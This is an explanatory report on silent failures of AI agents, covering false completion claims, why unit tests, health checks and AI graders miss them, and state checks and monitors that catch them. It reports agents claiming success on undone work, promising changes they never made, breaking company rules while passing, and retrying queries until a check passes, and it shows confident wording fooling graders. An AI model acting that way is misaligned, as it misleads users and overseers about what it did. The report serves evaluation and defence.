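A single successful trial of a workflow is little evidence that Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, will work reliably in service, because its results were mixed on 408 of the 507 workflows. GPT-6 Astra has nearly the same success rate but is much more consistent. Running an inconsistent agent again can help, but only if something indicates that the first attempt failed. Reddy and colleagues make this point about their airline agent, whose failures usually produced no error that could trigger a second attempt.

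The ThinkingBox study shows that Claude Opus 5 failed in about a third of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in about 42%, but not how many of those failures were silent, because it does not count completion claims. For 477 of the 507 workflows, its verdict does not depend on what the agent told the user.

The closest it comes to measuring false claims of success is an analysis of 79,853 failed runs, pooled across 12 of the models. In 85% of them, the agent ended with a normal closing message that contained no question. In 81%, it had also made at least one call that changes records, and in 67%, it had done both and the last tool reply contained no explicit errors. Someone who monitored only these signals would have mistaken most of the failures for finished work.

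The 85% counts normal endings, so it could overstate or understate the share of failures that are silent. A message that politely explains why the agent could not help would be counted, while a false claim followed by "Is there anything else?" would be left out because it contains a question.

In the same analysis, 95% of the failed runs that ended normally included a call that changes records, which suggests that the AppWorld pattern of reading without changing anything is not typical here. Among all failed runs, 78% left a wrong value in some field, 43% contained a change nobody had asked for, and 25% lacked a required change. A deployer who checks only whether the agent changed something would catch few of these failures.

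Li, Ko and colleagues also assigned each failed run to a main category. In about 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96% of Claude Opus 5's, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. The logs of these runs contain a warning that a deployer could look for. The category does not show whether the agent told the user about the warning, and the researchers note that agents sometimes carried on as if the failed action had worked.

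Agents in other office simulations report trouble fairly often. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether agents can find and complete work on their own in a simulated workplace. Its agents stopped to ask or reported that they were blocked more than three times as often as they claimed to have finished when they had made no change that could be graded. But this category of false claims is narrow and excludes agents that edit the wrong document and then announce success.

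*OfficePrism* (2026) describes a false claim that would convince a careful reader. A user wants to switch off the automatic replies on his email account. The agent picks the right account out of two, calls the right tool and reports success, quoting the new setting and the time of the update as evidence. But it has entered text where the system expects a yes-or-no value, and software commonly treats any text as "yes", so the automatic replies stay on. The quoted evidence is genuine, and the user would have to know how the system interprets that field to see the mistake.

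### A browser agent that never reported failure

In a small browser-agent experiment, no agent reported a failure in any of 160 runs. An independent experimenter built the test alone and described it in an online forum post. The agent clicked or filled in one element of a web page at a time, then stated the result. Separate software then checked the page against a success condition that the experimenter had set in advance and not shown to the agent.

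The main comparison used two models, Mistral Small and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, on four tasks with 20 runs each. The table gives the number of silent failures.

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a set number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate changing controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete all elements but one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

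In total, 91 runs failed silently, 64 succeeded, and five reached the step limit without a conclusion. Silent failures made up 57% of runs and 95% of failures, or 100% of failures excluding the five unconcluded runs. Claim precision was 41% (64 of 155). Every finished run ended with a claim of success, so nobody could use the claim to tell which of them had succeeded.

The experimenter concluded that neither model is more reliable in general, because gpt-oss-120b did worse on the second task and much better on the fourth, the deletion task. Only the difference on the deletion task is clear. The other differences, 18 versus 20 failures out of 20 and 20 versus 19, could easily be chance. The ranking may depend on the task, but the results fit equally well with gpt-oss-120b being the better model and two of the tasks being too hard for both. The experimenter acknowledges that the argument rests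 largely on one row of results.

In one run of the login task, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, entered the username and password and clicked the login button. The page then showed a "Logout" link, which the agent correctly took to mean that it had logged in. Instead of stopping there, it clicked the link and logged itself out. In its final report, the agent stated that a "Login" link was present, "indicating a successful login", when the link actually showed that it was logged out.

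This happened in 34 of 89 runs, or 38%, although the rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60% with the same code and instructions. When the experimenter added three harmless links at the top of the page, moving "Logout" from first to fourth place, the failure did not occur in any of the 26 runs. The agent was no better at recognising that it was done, but the element it tended to click next no longer undid its work. Position alone does not explain the failure, because Mistral Small never clicked "Logout" on the original page, where it was the first link.

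The percentages from this experiment deserve little weight. One person designed the tasks, ran the agents and checked the results, and found five measurement errors in the test software. Twenty runs per task are enough to distinguish a model that always fails from one that never does, but not to measure much finer differences. The experimenter built two more tasks to reproduce the logout problem, saw no silent failures in ten runs, and so withdrew an earlier claim that browser agents in general behave this way. At the time of the post, nobody else had repeated the work. Groq, which hosted the Llama model, stopped offering it partway through the project, so the planned follow-up was impossible. Meta has published the model's weights, so someone could still run it elsewhere, though not with an identical setup.

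Mistral Small reported no failures in its 80 undisturbed runs. In one variation, the experimenter broke the session halfway through the login task by deleting the cookies and reloading the page, which brought back the login form. The model then reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs, close to the rate at which the agents in Kraishan's trials reacted to an explicit tool error.

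## Why software tests and AI graders pass failed work

Companies that build or use agents usually try to catch failed work in three ways. Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of software on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. Health checks monitor whether services and scheduled jobs are running normally. AI graders are language models that read the record of a run and judge whether it succeeded.

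| Defence | What it reads | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The software's output on inputs chosen in advance | Inputs and requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| Health check | Error codes, response times, whether a job ran | Whether a normal-looking reply is correct |
| AI grader | The request, the agent's messages and usually its tool calls | Anything in the environment that never appeared in the record |

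Health checks are the weakest of the three against silent failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a silently failed run raises no exception, returns no error code and takes no longer than usual.

### Code that passes its tests

Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, built an agent that analyses Airbnb listings in New York. When a user asked whether mean prices differed significantly between boroughs, the agent retrieved the means and standard deviations but not the number of listings in each borough. It then ran a statistical test using five, the number of boroughs, as the sample size. The code ran without an error, but the result was meaningless. A unit test on the means would have passed because they were correct.

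Code that passes its tests can also be insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* ran seven agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses for one or several cooperating agents) on 150 programming tasks, each involving a known type of security weakness. Of the 1,030 usable runs, 252 produced code that passed the available tests but that automatic security checks flagged as suspicious. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 as insecure.

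In one case, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user input, which allowed attackers to insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but it kept the call that executed the text. The program still had the vulnerability, but it passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs, which it handled correctly.

Some of the frameworks add an AI reviewer. In another case, a planning agent divided a task into reading a file and formatting the response, but left out the need to restrict users to a safe folder. A second agent wrote the code to this plan. The reviewer checked that the code did everything in the plan and approved it, even though users could request files from outside the folder. The study found that reviewers rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases, but those cases had all survived review, so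 they cannot show how many weaknesses the reviewers caught.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, and in 36 it added one that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, it introduced a weakness that the original code did not have. All runs used GPT-4o mini, and the researchers chose tasks to find many kinds of failure, not to represent ordinary programming work, so the count does not indicate how often current coding agents write insecure code. But a stronger model would not improve the tests, since a test with only harmless inputs passes safe and unsafe code alike.

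### One assistant with 4,286 unit tests

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly summary of saved notes, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which automatically audit whether the system follows its own rules. The tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% came to light when a person noticed something odd in the output, such as an unusually shallow digest.

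In four incidents, the system turned faulty or misleading material into plausible news or advice. In one, a malformed character in text from the web cut a request short, and the service that received the request returned an error. The job handled errors incorrectly and stored the error message with its findings. A language model asked to find common themes in those findings then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to its owner as a routine insight. There was no such crisis, and the episode is unrelated to the later break-in at that company. The most important repair changed a single line so that error messages went to a separate channel.

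The checks could fail silently too. For months, the software looked for the instructions for 67 of them in the wrong field, so they ran empty code and always passed. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which passed when it should have failed. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

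Wu studied one system as its only human operator, and Claude helped build the system, analyse the incidents and draft the paper. Nobody independent classified the failures. The collection excludes problems that unit tests caught in time, so the tests' poor record partly reflects how Wu selected the incidents. It also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet. Still, the study shows that a system can pass thousands of checks while producing faulty output for weeks.

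Companies whose agents handle thousands of conversations a day use AI graders mainly because their staff can't read them all. The owner of a personal assistant can read everything it sends, but Wu tried a grader too. It reviewed the previous day's output and found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also reported that a text was cut off when it was complete.

### What graders make of a silent failure

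Advani tested five AI graders on 295 of his customer-service runs. The graders were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. He ran each grader with five prompts and also gave three of the graders the benchmark's full task specification, including the list of expected actions. He scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen silent failure as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in every condition.

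| What the grader received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.576 | 0.488 |
| Record without the agent's closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
| Whole record and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 |
| Only the user's requests and the tool calls and results | 0.605 | 0.545 |
| Whole record, with an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 |
| Whole record and the full task specification | 0.632 | 0.529 |

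No combination exceeded 0.65. Adding the task specification to the whole record helped these two graders slightly but did not help Llama. It did not raise any grader above the best result without it. Missing information therefore cannot be the only problem, because a grader with a list of expected actions could have compared it with the actions in the record.

On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, graders had to tell silent failures from honest ones by looking only at the sequence of calls, without the replies. The best score was 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368, which is worse than chance, and its score fell to 0.274 when it also received the task and a hint that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change.

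According to Advani, graders pass failed work because it looks finished. In customer service, confident closing language creates that impression. Graders gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, to runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully" than to runs in which the agent admitted failure. On AppWorld, where there is no closing message, graders seemed to treat a long and varied sequence of calls as a sign of success, even if none of the calls changed anything.

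The explanation is probably right but incomplete. A grader should be more confident that a run failed if the agent admits it, so the gap in scores is not in itself an error. Removing the closing message helped four of the five graders, but all five stayed at or below 0.64. If closing language were the main cause, removing the message should have largely solved the problem.

A grader's accuracy also depends on what it can see and what it is told to do. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A grader that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the fault-free versions equally often, because what it saw was identical, so its flags were not evidence of a fault. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and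 none of 100 fault-free runs. The turn-by-turn instruction did little to help Advani's graders, perhaps because one planted fault in a scripted setting is much easier to find than the failures in a real conversation.

Sometimes the record lacks the evidence a grader needs. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to a group, as requested. The record looks like a routine internal email, but the group includes an address outside the company, which only a query of the membership list would reveal. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that a grader with a fixed record cannot fetch missing evidence before it decides. For agents that operate phones, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that graders can also fail a completed task because the change does not show on the screen.

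### Simple statistical detectors

Advani also trained detectors that are much simpler than a language model. They count words and word pairs in a customer-service run, or calls and call pairs in an AppWorld run, and learn from labelled examples which ones are typical of silent failures. On tasks outside their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 for tau2-bench and 0.95 for AppWorld. They score a run in about a millisecond, while an AI grader takes four seconds.

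In a scenario where a company's staff review the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the detector caught 72% of silent failures, although half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The best AI grader caught 13%.

That comparison exaggerates the detector's advantage. The published percentages imply that silent failures made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test but about 45% in the grader's. At 45%, even a perfect grader that flagged one run in ten would have caught only about 22% of the silent failures. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so it is fairer to compare the detector's 0.83 with the grader's 0.64, which still favours the detector.

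The 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful than it looks. Like the graders there, the detector separated silent failures from honest ones, which a deployer can already do by reading the agent's status field. The deployer still needs a way to separate silent failures from successes.

The detectors also depend heavily on the vocabulary of their training data. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. One version recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 silent and 100 honest failures from the new domain, but a company would first have to find the silent ones by other means. Naagarajan and Streif tested a different text detector that measures how far a run's wording is from that of known successes. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they changed the language model that simulated the customer. On another set of 660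 runs, the detector scored 0.551, lower than the 0.640 obtained from the length of the record alone.

A confidently worded closing message can also mislead detectors and AI graders. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success. The tasks were still undone, so the detector should have flagged all 50 as silent failures, but it flagged only 10. Two AI graders each changed their verdicts in 11 of 45 cases, presumably from failure to success. Advani describes both results as flips in 20 to 25% of cases, but a flip was the correct response for the detector, so its 20% flip rate means it missed 80% of the silent failures.

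Naagarajan and Streif also tried a detector that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Its AUROC was 0.787 overall and 0.624 on failures without any tool error. Many of the failures they studied ended with the agent transferring the customer to a human, which Advani would count as honest. Most deployers could not use this method because they rent a model from its developer and cannot see its activations.

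### Whether newer graders do better

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran a larger test than Advani's, with 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of the same benchmark. The main grader, GPT-4.1 mini, is no newer than Advani's graders, which date from 2024 and 2025. It passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark's state check had failed. When it graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so its errors were consistent rather than random.

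Faulty answer keys do not explain this result. Im and a colleague also labelled 120 runs by hand without seeing the key. Their labels, weighted to represent all the runs, imply that about 43% had failed the customer. The grader wrongly passed about 40% of all runs and wrongly failed about 2%.

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent had made a change that the company's rules forbid. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, even when given the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 without them. When given the rules, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. People also found compliance hard to judge, and the two labellers agreed in 74% of cases. No automatic method did better than answering "compliant" every time.

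A grader that fails more runs is not necessarily better at telling good runs from bad. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked graders to mark the step where a run went wrong or say there was no mistake. Two graders based on GPT-6 called only 1 of 47 failed runs faultless, but they also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 called 11 and 13 of the failed runs faultless. The false-alarm rate is uncertain with only ten successful runs, but one human reviewer found no mistakes in those ten runs and another found a mistake in only one.

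Some graders do well at both. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested recent models as graders on 292 runs by web-browsing agents. GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached an AUROC of about 0.92 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.93, far above any result in Advani's study. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, the most conservative of four graders passed only 2 of 56 runs that people had judged failures.

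Better models probably account for part of the improvement, but the tasks are also different. Subramanian's runs come from AgentRewardBench, an expert-labelled collection. Its web tasks have no company rulebook, so a grader does not have to work out whether a change was allowed. The agents in the collection were also fairly weak, with success rates between 17% and 33%, and weak agents may fail in more obvious ways.

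*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined this possibility in the same collection. On average, 14 AI graders accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, but 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. They also seemed to accept the strongest agent's failures most often, although four agents are too few to establish a trend. If the trend is real, a grader tested on last year's agent will miss more of this year's failures.

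Even a grader with an AUROC of 0.93 leaves a deployer with a lot of checking. Such a grader might catch 85% of silent failures and wrongly flag 15% of successes. The hypothetical agent described earlier made 880 completion claims, of which 80 were false. The grader would flag 68 of those silent failures and miss the other 12. It would also flag 120 successful runs, so staff would have to check 188 runs, nearly two-thirds of them false alarms.

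## Checking the result instead of the agent's report

An employee reviewing one of those 188 flagged runs would probably skip the transcript and look up the refund in the airline's database. A state check uses software to do this for every run, in five steps.

1. Before the run, the tester writes down what must be true at the end and saves a copy of the starting state.
2. The tester keeps this condition hidden from the agent.
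3. The agent works until it stops, and the harness saves its final report.
4. Separate software reads the files, database or web page and compares them with the condition.
5. The tester records the agent's claim next to the result. If the two disagree, the result decides whether the run succeeded.

Fixing the condition first prevents the tester from adjusting it to fit the outcome. Hiding it prevents the agent from working towards the test instead of the task, but a public test is difficult to hide. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from public software projects, with tests that the agent does not see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. On one problem, the tests required a parameter that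 the task never explicitly asked for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

*τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, tests customer-service agents by comparing the whole database after each run with a target database. The designers prepare a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, and the target is the database those calls produce. A run passes if the two databases are equivalent. This works because the designers wrote each task so that the company's rules and the customer's wishes allow only one outcome.

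### Checking a refund

Suppose a tester wants to check whether the airline's agent really updated the reservation and refunded $686.

| What the software reads | Condition for passing | Example of a failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on this reservation | Exactly one new refund of $686 | The agent claims a refund it never made |
| Destination of the refund | The card that paid for the ticket | The money goes to an old card |
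| The reservation | Contains the change the customer requested | The agent refunds the money but forgets the change |
| All other records | Same as before the run | The agent alters another passenger's booking |

The refund has to be new because the airline might have already paid one before the agent started. A check that accepted any refund of $686 would then pass an agent that did nothing. *Task-State Governance* (2026) prevents this by requiring evidence that the agent made the change. It also requires protected fields to have the same values as before, which is the purpose of the last row.

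Refunds can take time to appear in a database, so a check in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) can return "unknown" as well as true or false. The software can safely check again later because checking only reads the records. If it treated a delayed refund as a failed one, the agent might try again and pay the customer twice. The check also has to be complete, because one that only looked for the existence of a refund would pass a refund of $68.60 even if that was the wrong amount.

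A state check can also pass an agent for doing nothing. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that left the database unchanged but told the customer her refund was on its way could also pass. The tester therefore needs a record of what the agent told the customer, even when the database is correct.

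State checks can correct both false passes and false failures. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a checker that inspects the live computer or phone after an agent's run. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other graders passed the run, but the checker found the extra clips in media storage. In another case, both graders failed an agent, but the app's playback database showed that it had queued the right items in the right order.

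If the tester cannot read the environment directly, they may be able to reconstruct it from the tool log. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) rebuilds a shopping cart by reapplying every successful tool result in order. An AI grader judges only what cannot be determined from the records, such as the quality of the agent's messages to the customer. However, the reconstruction would be wrong if a tool wrongly reported success.

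### Comparing answers with tool output

A deployer can also check an answer before it reaches the user. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor to their runs with planned tool faults. The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, to give advice after an error appeared. It also reviewed the final answer.

An early version of the monitor asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The final version does most of the review in ordinary code. It looks for the answer's main values in the tools' output and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. If the answer contains nothing to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it. A language model then checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was given. After a veto, the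 agent can revise its answer once.

| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 32.1% |

The monitor helped least with partial data because it acts only after an error, and a shortened table doesn't cause one. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, it never acted. Recalculating the answer would not have helped much either. In the revenue example, adding up the same half of the rows gives 32,000 dollars again, so the monitor would accept the incomplete data just as the agent did. Without the language model's final check, the monitor did no better on partial data than no monitor at all, with fabrication at 40.7%.

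Some of the overall improvement may come from the stronger model's advice during the run. The monitor reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate by 6.9 points, but it also reduced the model's rate of correct answers by 5.7 points. The researchers found that the recalculation step was based on wrong interpretations of some tasks and rejected correct answers.

### Measuring before claiming

In computer-aided design, software can measure the agent's product exactly. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) gave four models written specifications for 13 mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. The models wrote code to build each part, and geometry software tested the parts against 122 checks in total. Each model attempted each part three times under each set of conditions, for 156 attempts per set.

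In one set, agents wrote the code once and reported whether they were done. In another, the harness ran the code and returned measurements of the part. It accepted a claim of completion only after the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. The measurements came without target values or a verdict, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification.

With the measurements and the rule, silent failures fell from 22 to 5 of 156. The study counts a failure as silent only if the agent explicitly claims completion and the code produces a valid solid shape that fails at least one check. It excludes false claims about code that produced no valid shape, presumably because an engineer would notice when trying to open the part. The improvement is larger if one counts all false claims, which the published figures imply fell from about 55, including 33 about code with no valid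 shape, to 5. Claim precision rose from 64% to 96%, and the share of correct parts rose from 64.1% to 77.6%.

To separate the effect of the rule from that of the measurements, the researchers gave agents the same measurements but let them claim completion for code they had not yet measured. This produced 14 silent failures and a claim precision of 68%. The difference between 14 and 5 could be chance (*p* = 0.056), and for two of the models the compared runs were three months apart. The difference in claim precision is far too large to be chance. Measurements alone therefore seem to make claims little more reliable if an agent can change its code and report success without measuring again.

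The rule does not guarantee that an agent acts on the measurements. DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose hole should have run through its full 30 mm length. The measurements showed that the hole stopped at 15 mm. The agent mentioned this in its final reply but still reported the part as done.

### Withholding a number that fails a check

The design study had specifications to check against, but a deployer who asks a research database for a count does not know the answer in advance. SilentGuard, the system proposed in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, checks whether the database's answers are consistent with each other. For any two conditions *A* and *B*, the counts *N* should satisfy:

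*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose a catalogue contains 150 human samples, 30 of them from the liver. An agent asks for the number of human liver samples. The harness also requests the number of human samples not from the liver and the total number of human samples. If the service works, it returns 30, 120 and 150, and the first two add up to the third. If it ignores the liver condition, it returns 150 each time, and the first two add up to 300 instead of 150.

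When a count fails this test twice, the harness withholds it from the agent and accepts only counts that pass. If the agent keeps offering counts that fail, the harness reports that the count cannot be determined. With seven open models, this reduced wrong answers in faulted runs from 74.0% to 1.7%, while the warning described earlier left 70.1% wrong. Another version also accepted only counts that passed but left the failed count visible. Up to 24.8% of its answers were wrong, depending on the model, because agents kept trying different queries until one passed.

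SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. In faulted runs, correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. The researchers combined the faulted and fault-free results to estimate what happens when a quarter of runs meet a fault. SilentGuard then answers 67% of tasks and gets 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, agents answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. Converted to 100 tasks, the figures are:

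| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SilentGuard | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| With SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |

The deployer loses about three correct answers and avoids about twenty wrong ones. This is a good trade-off if someone can follow up on the unanswered questions.

These figures apply to faults the test can detect. If a service treats "liver" as matching "liverwort" in every query, the counts are wrong but still add up, so the test misses the fault. On six types of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the system, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. With real research APIs and slightly wrong documentation, they fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, but a simpler check that rejects filter names the API does not list did equally well.

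The researchers also tested a harness that tried to repair suspect counts by calculating them another way. On the six new types of fault, it returned more correct counts than SilentGuard (79 against 41) but also more wrong ones (102 against 53). It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, which would have given users particular reason to trust them.

### Known answers and opinions

Checking against a known answer also makes graders more consistent. The two graders that Kaynar and colleagues compared agreed on 94% of runs when using the answer key, but on only 67% when classifying behaviour.

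Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would be expected to agree if each used every label as often as it actually did but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The graders' kappa was 0.91 with the known answer and 0.58 when classifying behaviour. A kappa of 0.91 implies that the graders would have agreed on about a third of the runs by chance, since (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) is about 0.91.

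A high kappa does not show that the graders are right. Both were Anthropic models and might make the same mistakes. The main grader in Im's study repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but passed most of the failed runs.

In the design study, a mechanical engineer reviewed 81 parts without seeing the automatic verdicts, and agreement between the two gave a kappa of 0.64. Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned one bracket, and kappa rose to 0.87 when it was excluded. The bracket's specification gave a base of 60 by 40 mm and an 8 mm wall, but did not make clear whether the wall stood on the base or beside it. The part could therefore be 40 or 48 mm deep, and somebody had to decide which was correct even though the software measured the depth exactly.

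Many tasks do not have one correct result. A customer might be happy with either of two flights, but if the target database contains only one of them, an agent that books the other fails the check. With a market report, a tester can check that the cited documents exist and the columns add up, but no database records whether the recommendation is sound. State checks work best for tasks that change records in a predictable way, so a good score on them is weak evidence that an agent gives good advice.

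### Correct results from a broken procedure

An agent can leave the database in the correct state after breaking the rules or misinforming the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and used GPT-5 to review the transcripts. They counted a successful run as corrupt if the agent violated any of six requirements, which included following the company's rules, describing them correctly, reporting data accurately and respecting the customer's wishes.

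Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral) of the benchmark's successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi (68% against 61%), but after the researchers removed corrupt successes, Kimi was ahead (27% against 16%).

A small misstatement of policy disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does, so these percentages do not measure harm. The researchers read all 131 corrupt airline successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They read only runs that the grader had flagged, so their check does not show how many violations the grader missed. GPT-5 also graded its own runs, which is a reason for caution about its comparatively good result.

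In one recurring pattern, GPT-5 promised a change after the customer had confirmed it, then never called the tool. The test itself sometimes caused accidental successes of this kind, because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent had no chance to act, but the run still passed.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one rule violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on tau2-bench. Some violations were trivial, such as when the agent correctly added $248 and $259 without using the calculator tool the rules required. The share of corrupt successes therefore depends heavily on which rules the tester considers important.

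Advani points out that corrupt successes are separate from the false claims he counted, because his runs had all failed the benchmark. To find both, a deployer needs the state check and a review of the tool log against the company's rules. That review can also go wrong, as Reddy and colleagues' baggage check did.

### Faulty checks

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82), even though three experts had approved every problem when OpenAI assembled the set.

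Most of the faulty tests rejected correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which was not in the description, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Like the faulty answer keys in τ-bench, such tests can inflate counts of silent failures.

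OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so this audit was unlikely to find tests that pass bad work. OpenAI did find such tests when it later audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks that it had recommended as a replacement. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the fault that human reviewers named most often was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. A review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

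Rodrigues and colleagues found similar gaps in their own checks. After a critical review of the test suite, they added requirements such as the depth of each hole and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection. One was an 8 mm thick plate whose holes should have gone all the way through but were only 5 mm deep. The engineer's review also found parts that the checks had wrongly failed. Excluding the ambiguous bracket, he passed 3 of the 18 parts that the main results counted as silent failures. He is a co-author of the study, though he wrote neither the specifications nor the grader.

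One of the browser-agent experimenter's five measurement errors was in a script meant to test whether silent failures had a pattern that successful runs lacked. The script looked for the pattern only in silent failures and never labelled the successes, so it could only print 100%. The experimenter took this as confirmation, though it was no evidence for the idea. A corrected version labelled every run and confirmed the idea, finding the pattern in all 17 silent failures it examined.

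Another error made the agent look more reliable than it was. The experimenter wanted to see how the agent would react to unexpected changes to the page, but the harness accidentally described them in the agent's instructions. Silent failures disappeared in three sets of runs, and for a few hours the experimenter believed the changes had prevented the failures. Two of the five errors were discovered only because the harness happened to record a detail that exposed them.

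People are most likely to look for mistakes in a check they wrote when its result surprises them. OpenAI began to question SWE-bench Verified when progress on it slowed, but the browser experimenter, who saw a score of 100%, had no reason to reopen the script. Someone who did not write the check and expects no particular result has more reason to test it, for example by giving it a run known to have failed. That person needs the check's code and the records of individual runs, because a published score of 100% doesn't show whether the script could have printed anything else.

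## Why a developer's own testing can miss failures

In several recent cases, users or another company noticed a problem with an AI agent before its developer did, or the developer had the evidence for weeks before acting on it. This happened even though developers should be best placed to find their agents' failures, since they have the code of their own checks, the records of their test runs and engineers who can trace a failure to its source.

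### Problems that users noticed first

In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

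| Bug | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers were worse | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 and 12 September |

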